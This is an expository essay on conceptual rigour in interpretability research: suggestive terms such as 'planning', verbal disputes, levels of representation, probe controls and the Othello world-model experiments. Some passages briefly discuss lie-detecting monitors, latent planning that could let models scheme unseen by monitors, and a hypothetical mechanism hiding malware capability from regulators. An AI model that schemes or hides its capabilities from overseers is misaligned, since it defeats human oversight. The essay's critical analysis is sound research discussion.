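In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) found the same habit in machine learning. They use "suggestive definition" to mean coining a technical term that already has an everyday meaning, which brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. One of their examples is "reading comprehension". They cite an analysis of a dataset of questions about news stories, which found that 73 per cent of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2 per cent required more than one. The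 rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A program could therefore answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly by finding the right sentence each time. Saying that the program "is good at reading comprehension" suggests that it can also follow an argument down a page. We can avoid that suggestion by calling the dataset Q7 and saying that the program "scores 70 per cent on Q7".

A conclusion that disappears in this test may still be true. For example, physicists have justified many conclusions that "temperature" supports and "T9" would not. The test shows which conclusions need separate evidence, but not how much evidence is enough, and McDermott's phrase "some part of understanding" doesn't specify that either. It is better to replace the word in a draft than in print. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later papers will confuse readers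 whether they adopt the term or replace it.

### Ban the word and restate the disagreement

William James described a quarrel about whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. The people quarrelling agree about where the man and the squirrel went.

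Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to detect such quarrels without having to work out what the word means:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it about which the parties still disagree, and whose truth or falsity would help settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it is probably verbal.

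Suppose a language model answers "408" when asked for 17 × 24, without writing any steps. One researcher says it reasoned and another says it didn't. If they restate their claims without the word "reason", the first might say that the model computed 340 and 68 and added them, and the second that it had memorised the answer, which is a disagreement they can test. But if both accept that the model computed 340 and 68 and added them, and the second objects only that reasoning has to be written down, they disagree about what "reasoning" means and have nothing to test.

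When two sides define a word differently, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own subscripted word. If one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask, for example, which of them moral responsibility requires. Similarly, with "What is a belief?", he would rather ask what we want beliefs to explain, and which states could explain it, than which of those states is really belief.

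Chalmers presents the method as a rule of thumb. It can fail with very basic words, because a language may have no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, its speakers could not restate a moral dispute without it, but the dispute might still be real. The result also depends on who is arguing, since two people may disagree over a sentence only because they use a word differently, while two others disagree over the same sentence because they disagree about the facts. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* adds that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because they are accusing the participants of arguing about nothing. A brief, unsuccessful attempt to restate the debate does not meet that burden.

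Banning a word also doesn't help people who wrongly believe they agree. Two laboratories may both report that their models plan and never argue about it, even though they mean different things by "plan".

### Compare the accepted measures

A rower who is 1.85 metres tall and weighs 104 kilograms has a body mass index of 30.4, which counts as obese. If 12 per cent of her weight is fat, a doctor who measures body fat will call her lean. Both measurements are correct. For most patients it makes little difference whether "obese" refers to body mass index or body fat, but when describing her, the doctor has to specify which one is meant.

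Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar split in language models that write rhyming couplets. They gave each model a first line, such as one ending in "fright", and had it write a second line to rhyme. To test whether the model had already prepared its rhyme at the line break, before it began the second line, they trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break.

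They then replaced the model's state at the line break with its state from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma, at the layer where this worked best, the second line ended in the other rhyme 63 per cent of the time. This figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, with rates for single pairs ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. In Qwen and Llama, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so these two models seem to use the state at "fright" when they produce the rhyme.

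The probe suggests that Qwen3-32B plans its rhyme at the line break, but the replacement suggests that it doesn't. Ma and Rui therefore use two terms. They call a state from which a probe can read the rhyme a "planning-compatible representation", and a state whose replacement changes the rhyme a "causally active planning site". They note that the first can occur without the second, because the state at the line break may pick up the rhyme word just because the model attends to that word.

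Conflicting measurements do not always mean that a word is ambiguous. If a bathroom scale reads three kilograms more than the one at the clinic, we repair the scale and don't redefine "weight". If researchers who knew of a conflict would discard one measure as faulty, they need a better instrument, but if they would keep both, the word covers two things. Agreement between measures on one system is only weak evidence that a word is clear. Someone who had tested only Gemma might have concluded that a probe was enough.

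### Ask what depends on the word

Verbal disputes can matter, and Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. A court, for example, has to decide whether a killing was murder, and the answer affects how long someone spends in prison. Even when banning a word shows that a dispute is verbal, the dispute may still need settling if someone will act on the answer.

Suppose a company tests a monitor on 1,000 false statements by a language model. The monitor flags 950 of them, and the company advertises that it detects 95 per cent of lies. Williams and colleagues report that philosophers usually take a lie to be an assertion that the speaker does not believe, so honest mistakes and false lines in a story are not lies. If only 100 of the 1,000 statements were lies, the monitor could have missed 50 of those and detected only half. The difference between lies and other false statements doesn't matter to an encyclopedia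 publisher who wants to catch both, but it matters to a bank that is deciding whether to let the model advise customers unsupervised and worries that it will mislead them on purpose.

Almost any word could matter to some imaginable decision, so the test works only with a decision that somebody actually faces. The reader then has to ask whether that decision would change with the word's meaning. Even if it would, a definition may not be enough to settle the decision. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms in a model that researchers might all label "deceptive". One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from users with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A developer should probably remove only the first, but she couldn't work that out from a definition of "deceptive"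 that covers all three.

### The tests applied to a paper on planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is a fair paper to try the tests on because it defines its main word and reports its weak results. It studies whether language models plan what they will write without putting the plan into words. In one task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to write "accountant", it first has to choose "an" over "a".

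Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that suit it (backward planning). Completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" would normally fail the backward planning condition because, even if the model represents Austin before writing "is", it would have written "is" anyway.

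The experiments used five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". To examine the models' internal computation, the experiments used transcoders, auxiliary models that re-express part of a network's computation as many features, few of which are active at once. In the accountant example, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely. When a model had chosen wrongly, multiplying them by five made the correct article more likely. Both effects appeared almost only where the correct article was "an".

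If we replace "latent planning" with "K7", and let it mean only that the two conditions hold, the main results still hold. The largest model K7s in the article task, and K7ing increases with model size. But Hanna and Ameisen introduce planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to reach a goal. The two conditions don't require a model to compare possible actions or put them in order, and a fixed association from "accountant" to "an" might be enough to meet them.

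The paper tested a simple version of this explanation, in which the features for "accountant" directly raise the probability of "an". Changing the planning features had much weaker effects when the model's other features were frozen so that only direct effects remained. This is good evidence for at least one intermediate step, probably through features that promote "a" or "an", but it is not evidence of reasoning, because an association can also have two steps. The paper also says that latent planning "could present AI safety risks" by letting models scheme (secretly pursue their own aims) without alerting the people who monitor them. This claim is properly hedged, but it is persuasive mostly because of the ordinary meaning of "planning". If "planning" is replaced with a made-up word, the claim "K7ing could allow models to scheme" would need an argument that leads from choosing "a" or "an"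 to pursuing an aim.

The next step is to restate the paper's disputes without the word. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Dong and colleagues (2025) treat a model as planning if a probe can predict features of its future output. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could probably do this for a model that only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though printing that sequence takes no planning. Without the word "planning", the two sides can still test whether the state that the probe reads causes the later text. Their dispute would be purely verbal only if they agreed that the state had no such effect and one side still called it a plan.

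*What's the plan?* (2026) is a harder case. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with as few as one billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen find that only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeed even at their simple tasks. The two papers seem to contradict each other, although both divide planning into a forward and a backward part and both require causal evidence. But Hanna and Ameisen also found planning features in models that did badly, and they call the mechanisms in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models "nascent". Part of the conflict may therefore be about how reliable a mechanism must be before it counts as planning. Someone could test how much by altering the state for a later word in the same small models, on the same prompts, and comparing how far the preceding words change.

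The different results for probes and replacements in Qwen3-32B are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which does not count probing as sufficient evidence. The Gemma results are harder to interpret when combining the two papers. Ma and Rui counted how often the second line ended in the other rhyme. This comes close to testing for forward planning, but it does not show whether the model chose the middle of the line to lead up to the rhyme. Gemma therefore has a "planning site" in Ma and Rui's sense, but it is unclear whether it plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. In Hanna and Ameisen's couplet experiment, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but "even large models seldom plan far ahead", so a reader who took "plans" in the weaker sense would report the opposite result.

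A failure to find a plan can be just as hard to interpret. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for plans at the line break in several open models and altered the state there, but this did not steer the rhyme across 8,640 composed lines. The paper offers three readings. The models may be too small, since the model in which researchers first reported such planning is 100 to 1,000 times larger. The plan may take a form that the tools cannot detect. Or the models may not choose the rhyme until they reach it. Only the last reading would justify saying that they do not plan.

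Someone who wants to predict when Qwen-3 will write "an" has little need to clarify the word "plan". The word matters more to a developer who oversees a model by reading its written reasoning and wants to know whether it could prepare something harmful without writing it down. She would be alarmed to read that "models plan silently" and reassured to read that "models seldom plan far ahead". This evidence justifies neither reaction, because the experiments concern a word or two in short texts, and the models are far smaller than the ones she is likely to be worried about.

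Hanna and Ameisen can keep using "planning" for what they measured, since they say what they mean by it. The word needs clarifying further in their opening remarks about reasoning and scheming, and wherever a reader compares their results with Ma and Rui's.

### Suggestive words as a guide to experiments

Familiar words can help researchers make discoveries. The word "planning" led them to an experiment they would not have thought of with a label like "K7". Hanna and Ameisen took their second condition from work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A person who plans to end on "rabbit" writes the rest of the line to suit it, so it was natural to check whether the model did too. Changing the model's representation of the planned word also changed the words before it.

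The critics of suggestive words largely accept this. McDermott wrote that AI researchers were right to be proud of exploring weird ideas, because there was no other way to make progress. Lipton and Steinhardt say that suggestive language, properly qualified, may convey "a fruitful source of inspiration". They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that switches off a network's units at random. The paper compares dropout with sexual reproduction at some length, but only in a section headed "Motivation", so a reader who finds the comparison far-fetched can skip it and still use the method.

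The objection is a good reason to use the word when deciding what to test, but a much weaker reason to use it when reporting the result. By then the experiment has been chosen, and the word can only add conclusions that the experiment did not support. The word can mislead even at the start, because a researcher who expects a plan may be satisfied when a probe finds the rhyme at the line break, and never check whether the model instead attends back to the first line.

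If a test finds no problem, the team can carry on, within limits that depend on the test. If every conclusion still holds when a meaningless label replaces the word, the word is harmless shorthand and can stay. If the parties can restate their disagreement without the word, they can run the experiment and define the word once they know the result. If two accepted measures agree, the team can use whichever takes less work when studying similar systems, though the difference between Gemma and Qwen shows that "similar" may have to be understood narrowly.

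A vague word does no harm while no decision depends on it, but later uses of the paper can change that. A paper that says a model "plans" its choice between "a" and "an" may not need to clarify "plans" until a developer cites the result as evidence that a model is safe to release.

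## Saying that a network represents something

A team that wants to write "the network represents P" has to decide how strong a claim it is making and then find evidence that supports a claim that strong.

### Information that a network carries, could use or does use

Baker and colleagues start with four questions about an internal state, which they illustrate with a rat looking for food in a maze:

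- Does the state carry information? It does if it depends statistically on some feature of the world, such as the texture of the walls.
- Is the information useful? Wall texture doesn't help a rat that is finding its way along the passages, but it helps one that is looking for a place to climb out.
- Is the information in a usable format? The signals leaving an eye contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further to extract it.
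- Does the system use the information? It does if the state affects what the rat does, or what another part of its brain does.

They then distinguish three levels at which researchers use "represents". At Level 1, a state only has to carry information. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for a goal, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the system must use it.

Level 1 lets researchers compare the layers of a network without first arguing about which ones "really" represent anything. They can ask, for example, whether a layer keeps everything a task requires and discards the rest. But a state at this level has too many contents, as the truth direction did. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture at once. Level 1 also has odd consequences for networks, because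 processing cannot add information about an input. The first layer of an image classifier therefore carries at least as much information about whether a picture shows a dog as the last layer does.

Level 2 explains the purpose of the intermediate layers, which is to put the information into a form that is easier to read. The usual test is a linear probe, on the assumption that later layers can read whatever a linear probe can. A team whose probe succeeds has explained how the network could do its task, but the state it probed may still have no effect on anything. A failed probe doesn't rule out that the information is there in another format. The result also depends on what the team takes the task to be, and Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about that.

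Researchers work at Level 3 when they interfere with a state. Neuroscientists say that area MT of a monkey's brain represents the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgments of which way a field of dots is moving. Level 3 is also the most helpful level for explaining a particular mistake. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, an engineer can look for the internal state that made it close, as a real object would have.

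But showing that a state affects behaviour doesn't show what the state is about. A stroke could change how a frog catches its prey, but nobody would conclude that the stroke was about anything. Level 3 also excludes information that a system will use only later. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't use it yet, though it may help once she learns the language. A developer who plans to train a network further may therefore care more about Level 2.

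Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, because each suits different research. They also polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, asking at which level they think about representation and at which they publish. Some people thought at a higher level than they published, but nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that readers may mistake a report of what a probe found for a claim about use that its author believes only privately. *Representation with a capital 'R'* proposes to mark the difference by reserving the capital letter for states that have a functional use, though an audience at a talk could not hear it.

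### Why a firing pin is a problem

When a neuroscientist calls a cell an edge detector, she usually means that edges reliably make it fire. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that this way of picking out representations is no use to cognitive science. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, gives the example behind the argument, which runs like this:

1. On the receptor notion, a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it.
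2. Pulling the trigger of a gun regularly and reliably causes its firing pin to move.
3. The firing pin therefore represents whether someone has pulled the trigger.
4. That is absurd, so the receptor notion does not pick out representations.

By the same reasoning, rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. Ramsey asks anyone who calls a state a representation to say what job it does in the system that makes it a representation, which he calls the job description challenge. Ward (2026) follows him in separating this question from those about states we already take to be representations.

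The objection is clearly a problem for Level 1, but it also threatens Level 3. The pin's position carries information about the trigger and determines whether the gun fires. If a team finds a direction that a probe can read and that changes the output when they alter it, they have shown only that the direction shares these two properties with the pin.

Ramsey concludes that most of these states are causal relays. According to Sprevak's review of his book, Ramsey thinks cognitive science could call them that and continue much as before. An interpretability team could do the same with a unit that responds to dogs. The team could report, seemingly without leaving anything out, that dogs in the picture activate the unit and that the unit raises the probability of the answer "dog".

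Akagi agrees that the consequences are absurd, but in *Representation Re-construed* he doubts that the receptor notion fairly describes what scientists mean. Scientists don't say that firing pins represent triggers, so they must be relying on something more than reliable causes. Poldrack (2020) notes in *The physics of representation* that cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar much as neurons respond to stimuli, yet few philosophers would say that these cells represent it in the way that brains represent the contents of thought. One further requirement he suggests is that a representation can do its job when its usual cause is absent. For example, when experimenters stimulated certain cells in the visual cortex of mice, the mice behaved as if they had seen something that wasn't there.

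That requirement is too weak by itself, because someone can also push a firing pin forward without touching the trigger. Poldrack also requires the structure of the internal states to match the structure of what they represent. A map meets this requirement, since towns that are close together on the ground are close together on the paper, and a traveller can use the map to work out a route nobody has shown her. This requirement does more to exclude the pin, which has only two positions and so almost no structure to match. A single "dog" unit has no more structure than the pin, which is why the causal report seemed complete.

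### Being wrong about the world when the task is to predict text

Many philosophers require that a representation can be wrong. This rules out the firing pin, because nobody would say that a pin that slips forward is mistaken about the trigger. The requirement also brings back the difficulty about the brain area that responds alike to faces and electrical outlets. If a network state represents whatever causes it, then a state that responds to horses and to cows seen at night represents "horse or cow at night" and is never wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

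*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, shows how misrepresentation can cause problems for their methods. A team might search a network for a direction that responds only to horses. If the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, its actual horse representation will also respond to some cows, and the team will reject it or conclude that it has several meanings.

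The best-known solution appeals to function, as Millikan does when she compares representations with hearts. If the state's function is to respond to horses, its response to a cow is a malfunction. Hearts got their function through natural selection, and a network's states get theirs through training. Poldrack applies this to image classifiers. A change to a picture of a panda that is too small for people to see can make a classifier answer "gibbon". The classifier was trained to minimise errors in classifying objects, so "gibbon" is an error by the standard that shaped it.

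For a network trained to predict text, the same reasoning can give the wrong answer. Bats can see, but many people write that they are blind. Suppose that 70 of 100 training texts continue a certain sentence about bats with "blind", and count every other continuation as one alternative. Training penalises the network by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Its average penalty is then:

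- If it gives "blind" a probability of 0.7: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61
- If it gives "blind" a probability of 0.1: −0.7 ln 0.1 − 0.3 ln 0.9 ≈ 1.64

The network predicts text best by matching how often people mistakenly write that bats are blind. A state that makes "blind" more probable therefore does what training selected it to do. We can say that the state misrepresents bats, but only by a standard that we supply, much as we can say that a printed encyclopedia is wrong.

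Philosophers disagree about how much later training changes this. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports that Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that such models' outputs could be meaningful, because predicting missing words is a task purely within language. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied that fine-tuning, and perhaps some prompts, can give a model a standard of success other than predicting the next word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes the case for fine-tuning in more detail. If a model answers that bats are blind and human judges reject the answer because it is false, its falsehood is part of what changes the network, but this works only where the judges know the facts.

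We may not always need to wait for fine-tuning, because the function of a part can differ from the aim of the whole. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but the function of the heart is to pump blood, because that is how hearts helped animals leave descendants. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this idea to networks and assigns functions to weights by how they helped to reduce the penalty in training. Suppose that in a story Anna puts a key in a drawer and Ben later moves it to his coat. A network that keeps track of the key will predict the rest of the story better. If it has a state for the key's location and that state indicates the drawer at the end, the state has failed to do what made it useful in training. Good predictions here depend on the facts of the story, whereas in the example of the bats, what people write differs from what is true.

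To avoid appealing to history, one commenter on the dialogue proposes that a "horse" state that responds to a cow is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. This works well for an animal or a robot that will later see the cow. For a text predictor, someone still has to say which predictions count, because the network that writes "blind" makes a good prediction about the next word but a bad one about the bat.

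Functions that depend on history also create a practical problem. Philosophers discuss "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that forms by accident and so has no evolutionary past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that he would lack the history that classical theories of function use to fix content, although he behaves just like the original. If those theories are right, a researcher can't tell from a network's weights and activations alone whether it misrepresents something. The researcher also needs to know how the network was trained, which developers often don't publish.

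### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns several of these requirements into experiments. She considers a network performing a task *D*, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For an input *s*, the network produces activations *h*(*s*) at some layer and then an output. *Z* is a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The activations represent *Z* if they meet three criteria:

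- Information: the activations over the whole set of inputs, *h*(*D*), carry information about *Z*.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform *D*.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for *h*(*s*) to misrepresent *Z* for some input *s*.

Harding offers these as parts that a full theory would need, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The researcher chooses the task, and therefore the standard for errors. This avoids the difficulty about text prediction but doesn't solve it, because a state may then misrepresent something relative to one task but not another.

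The first criterion requires a successful probe. In information theory, the information that the activations carry about *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If singular and plural are equally common, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about number.

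To test the second criterion, Harding defines an intervention *a* that removes some of this information and leaves the rest of the state alone. Write *g*_Z for a probe that reads *Z* and *g*_Y for one that reads some other property *Y*. The intervention has to meet two conditions:

- H(*g*_Z(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > H(*g*_Z(*h*(*s*))), so the probe for *Z* becomes less certain.
- D_KL(*g*_Y(*h*(*s*)) ‖ *g*_Y(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) ≈ 0, so the probe for *Y* gives nearly the same answer as before. D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

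Both conditions must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the activations, because nobody knows how they do it. The second must also hold for every other property. No experiment can check all of this, so Harding suggests training several probes and controlling for the properties that might explain the network's behaviour.

The output must then get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. After "the man with the children", a network might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention removes information about number, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the network instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention has disturbed something other than number.

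For misrepresentation, the researcher looks at the network's failures. In Harding's invented example, a language model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, she changes the activations so that the probes move towards the true label, here "noun", while the probes for other properties stay put:

D_KL(*p*_Z(*s*) ‖ *g*_Z(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < D_KL(*p*_Z(*s*) ‖ *g*_Z(*h*(*s*)))

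where *p*_Z(*s*) is the true label, written as probabilities. If the model now accepts the sentence, the mistake about "waltzes" explains the failure. If it still rejects the sentence, the explanation was probably wrong, however confidently a probe reads "verb".

Ramsey would not be satisfied, because a gun's firing pin comes close to meeting all three criteria. Relative to the task of firing only when someone pulls the trigger, a pin that has slipped forward causes an error, and pushing it back corrects the error. Harding could reply that she is interested in complex tasks that have no clear explanation without representations, while a gun's firing can be explained very clearly without them. But a team that relies on this reply has to compare its explanation with a purely causal one, and passing the tests doesn't provide that comparison.

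### Why removing a direction can mislead

Iterative null-space projection is a common way of removing information about a property from a network's activations. The researcher trains a linear probe to predict the property, deletes everything the probe relies on from the activations, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. If the network's output then gets worse, this suggests but does not prove that the network was using the property.

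Harding finds two faults in that conclusion. The method considers only linear probes, and a nonlinear probe can sometimes still detect the property after the deletion. More seriously, the method doesn't protect other properties. If two probes rely on overlapping parts of the activations, deleting what one uses also alters what the other detects. Overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than activation dimensions.

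This can confuse the hypothesised content with another, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a statement has *h* = (2, 1), a probe for truth uses the direction (1, 0), and a probe for popularity, meaning how widely people believe the statement, uses (0.6, 0.8). The truth score is 2, and the popularity score is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Deleting the truth direction leaves (0, 1), which reduces the truth score to 0 but also reduces the popularity score to 0.8. If later layers used only popularity and ignored truth, the output would still change, and the team would report that the network uses truth.

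The deletion also goes further than Harding's condition requires. The probe only has to become less certain, but the projection makes it rate every answer equally likely. Harding suggests changing the activations in small steps and penalising any step that alters the other probes' answers. She allows that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the network represents if nobody can change one without changing the other.

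### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also do well for reasons that have little to do with the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe meant to find parts of speech. The probe might learn to match each word's activations to a label, such as "verb" for "walk", without using anything the network has computed about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels as a control task. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorizing the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than more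 flexible probes with similar accuracy. Probes trained on two layers of one language model predicted parts of speech with nearly the same accuracy but differed greatly in selectivity.

Low selectivity can result from the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights, and the control accuracy dropped substantially, probably because a trained network makes words easier to tell apart. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that a task in which every word has one fixed label is too unlike language, where "walk" can be a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose instead measuring how compactly someone could transmit the labels to a person who already had the activations. A probe that has to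 memorise words one at a time gives a longer description than one that finds a simple rule.

### One invented result at three levels

Suppose a team studies a network that completes sentences with "is" or "are". A linear probe at one layer identifies whether the subject is singular or plural in 95 per cent of 1,000 new sentences. As a control, the team randomly labels each noun A or B, and the same kind of probe predicts these labels with 90 per cent accuracy. The team then deletes the probe's direction, and the network changes its choice between "is" and "are" in 1 per cent of the sentences.

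| Claim | Verdict | What the team should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The layer carries information about number (Level 1) | Supported | Nothing further for this claim |
| The layer has number in a usable format (Level 2) | Weakly supported | Test the probe on nouns that were not in its training data |
| The network uses the layer's information about number (Level 3) | Not supported | Compare the deletion with random ones and check which sentences changed |
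| The layer sometimes misrepresents number | Not tested | Correct the state in sentences that the network got wrong |

The control score does not affect the first verdict. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so the activations do depend on number. But this claim is modest. The form of a noun usually shows its number, so the text would also depend on number before it entered the network.

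For the second claim, selectivity is only 5 percentage points, so the probe could have reached most of its score by learning the nouns one by one. In that case, the layer may have no general way of marking plurals that later layers could read, though it would still pass if "usable" means whatever a linear probe can read. The control task shows only that this is possible. Testing both probes on new nouns would show whether it happened. The control probe could only guess at the new nouns' random labels, so its score would fall to about 50 per cent. If the number probe still scored 95 per cent, it would have found something that holds for nouns in general.

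The third result is the easiest to misread. If deleting a random direction also changes 1 per cent of the choices, the team has no evidence that the network uses the direction it deleted. But if random deletions change almost nothing, 1 per cent could matter a great deal, depending on which sentences are affected. Perhaps only 20 of the 1,000 sentences were hard ones like "The key to the cabinets", in which a second noun differs in number from the subject. If all ten changes are among those 20, the deletion has changed the choice in half of the cases where keeping track of the subject matters most.

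A small effect also doesn't show that the network ignores number. The team should train a new probe after the deletion. If it scores 94 per cent, the information was still there in other directions, so the experiment did not test whether the network uses it. For now the team can write that the layer "carries information about number". "Represents number" would be correct at Level 1, but most readers would take it to mean more.

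### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known real case began with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each disc flips any line of the opponent's discs caught between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million game transcripts. Its input was only a list of moves such as "D3", and nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. The moves were random legal ones, so the network learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. It chose an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions.

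*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the question with a story in which you are playing Othello by calling out moves, and a crow outside the window begins to call out legal moves too. On the windowsill you find two kinds of seeds, arranged exactly like the pieces on your board. The obvious experiment is to move a seed and listen to what the crow calls next.

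Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about a quarter of squares when the network had random weights. Linear probes were wrong on more than a fifth of squares even in the trained network. The researchers then altered the activations until a probe classified one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 such cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

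This was already strong evidence at Level 3, but it was puzzling at Level 2 because the failure of the linear probes suggested that the board was in a format that was hard to read. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the labels had caused the failure. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, linear probes were right about 99 per cent of the time.

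If *m* is 1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and *t* is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, then the disc's colour is *t* × *m*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it can't compute that product even if it can read both *t* and *m*. The network was the same in both studies, but the first description of its content made it look as if it lacked a usable board.

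Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested how general the finding is by training seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and say that the features were highly similar across models. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier studies provided. It is stronger evidence that the first result wasn't peculiar to one network, but similar features don't show that each model uses them, so the study adds more at Level 2 than at Level 3.

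*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network uses its board in two steps, first updating it and then computing the legal moves from it. A firing pin has nothing like these intermediate steps. Simple rules about the board accounted well for the activity of roughly half of the 2,048 units examined in one layer, including units that respond when a diagonal move becomes legal. Switching off the units for a particular pattern damaged the network's predictions for that pattern five to ten times as much as its predictions for comparison patterns, which is the kind of expected damage Harding asks for.

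The linear probes treated the vehicles for "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" as unrelated directions, one for each combination of square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead treats squares and colours as separate concepts, using a probe that combines a part for the square with a part for its occupant. This probe finds structure that the directions share and that separate probes miss. The result bears on Ramsey's challenge, because 64 unconnected detectors would be easier to dismiss as relays than a system that handles every square in a related way.

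The game also avoids much of the difficulty about misrepresentation. The network learned by predicting the next token, like a language model, but its training games contained no illegal moves, so copying a common mistake about the board would never have improved its predictions. When Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to change a square, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. It is natural to say that the activations then misrepresented the position, although the experimenters had caused the error. To show that the network's own rare mistakes also come from misrepresenting the board, someone would have to correct the activations in those cases and see whether the illegal moves disappear.

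How much of the content comes from the network remains open. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) includes in its account the convention that links each move token to a particular square. The convention is needed because Othello looks the same if we turn the board through 180 degrees. If we renamed every move to match, so that C4 became F5, random games would be just as likely as before. Nothing in training therefore ties "C4" to one of these squares rather than the other. The experiments support the claim that the network represents how the discs are arranged relative to one another and whose they are. When we read "C4" as the name of the third square from the left in the fourth row, we add the claim that a certain direction stands for that square.

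## Saying that a network knows or believes something

The Othello experiments show that a network can represent a board and use the representation to choose its moves, but not that it knows or believes anything about the board. A person who pictures a disc on a square may believe it is there, or may only be imagining it there to plan a move. "Knows" also has several senses, and the same result can be evidence that a network knows something in one sense and that it doesn't in another.

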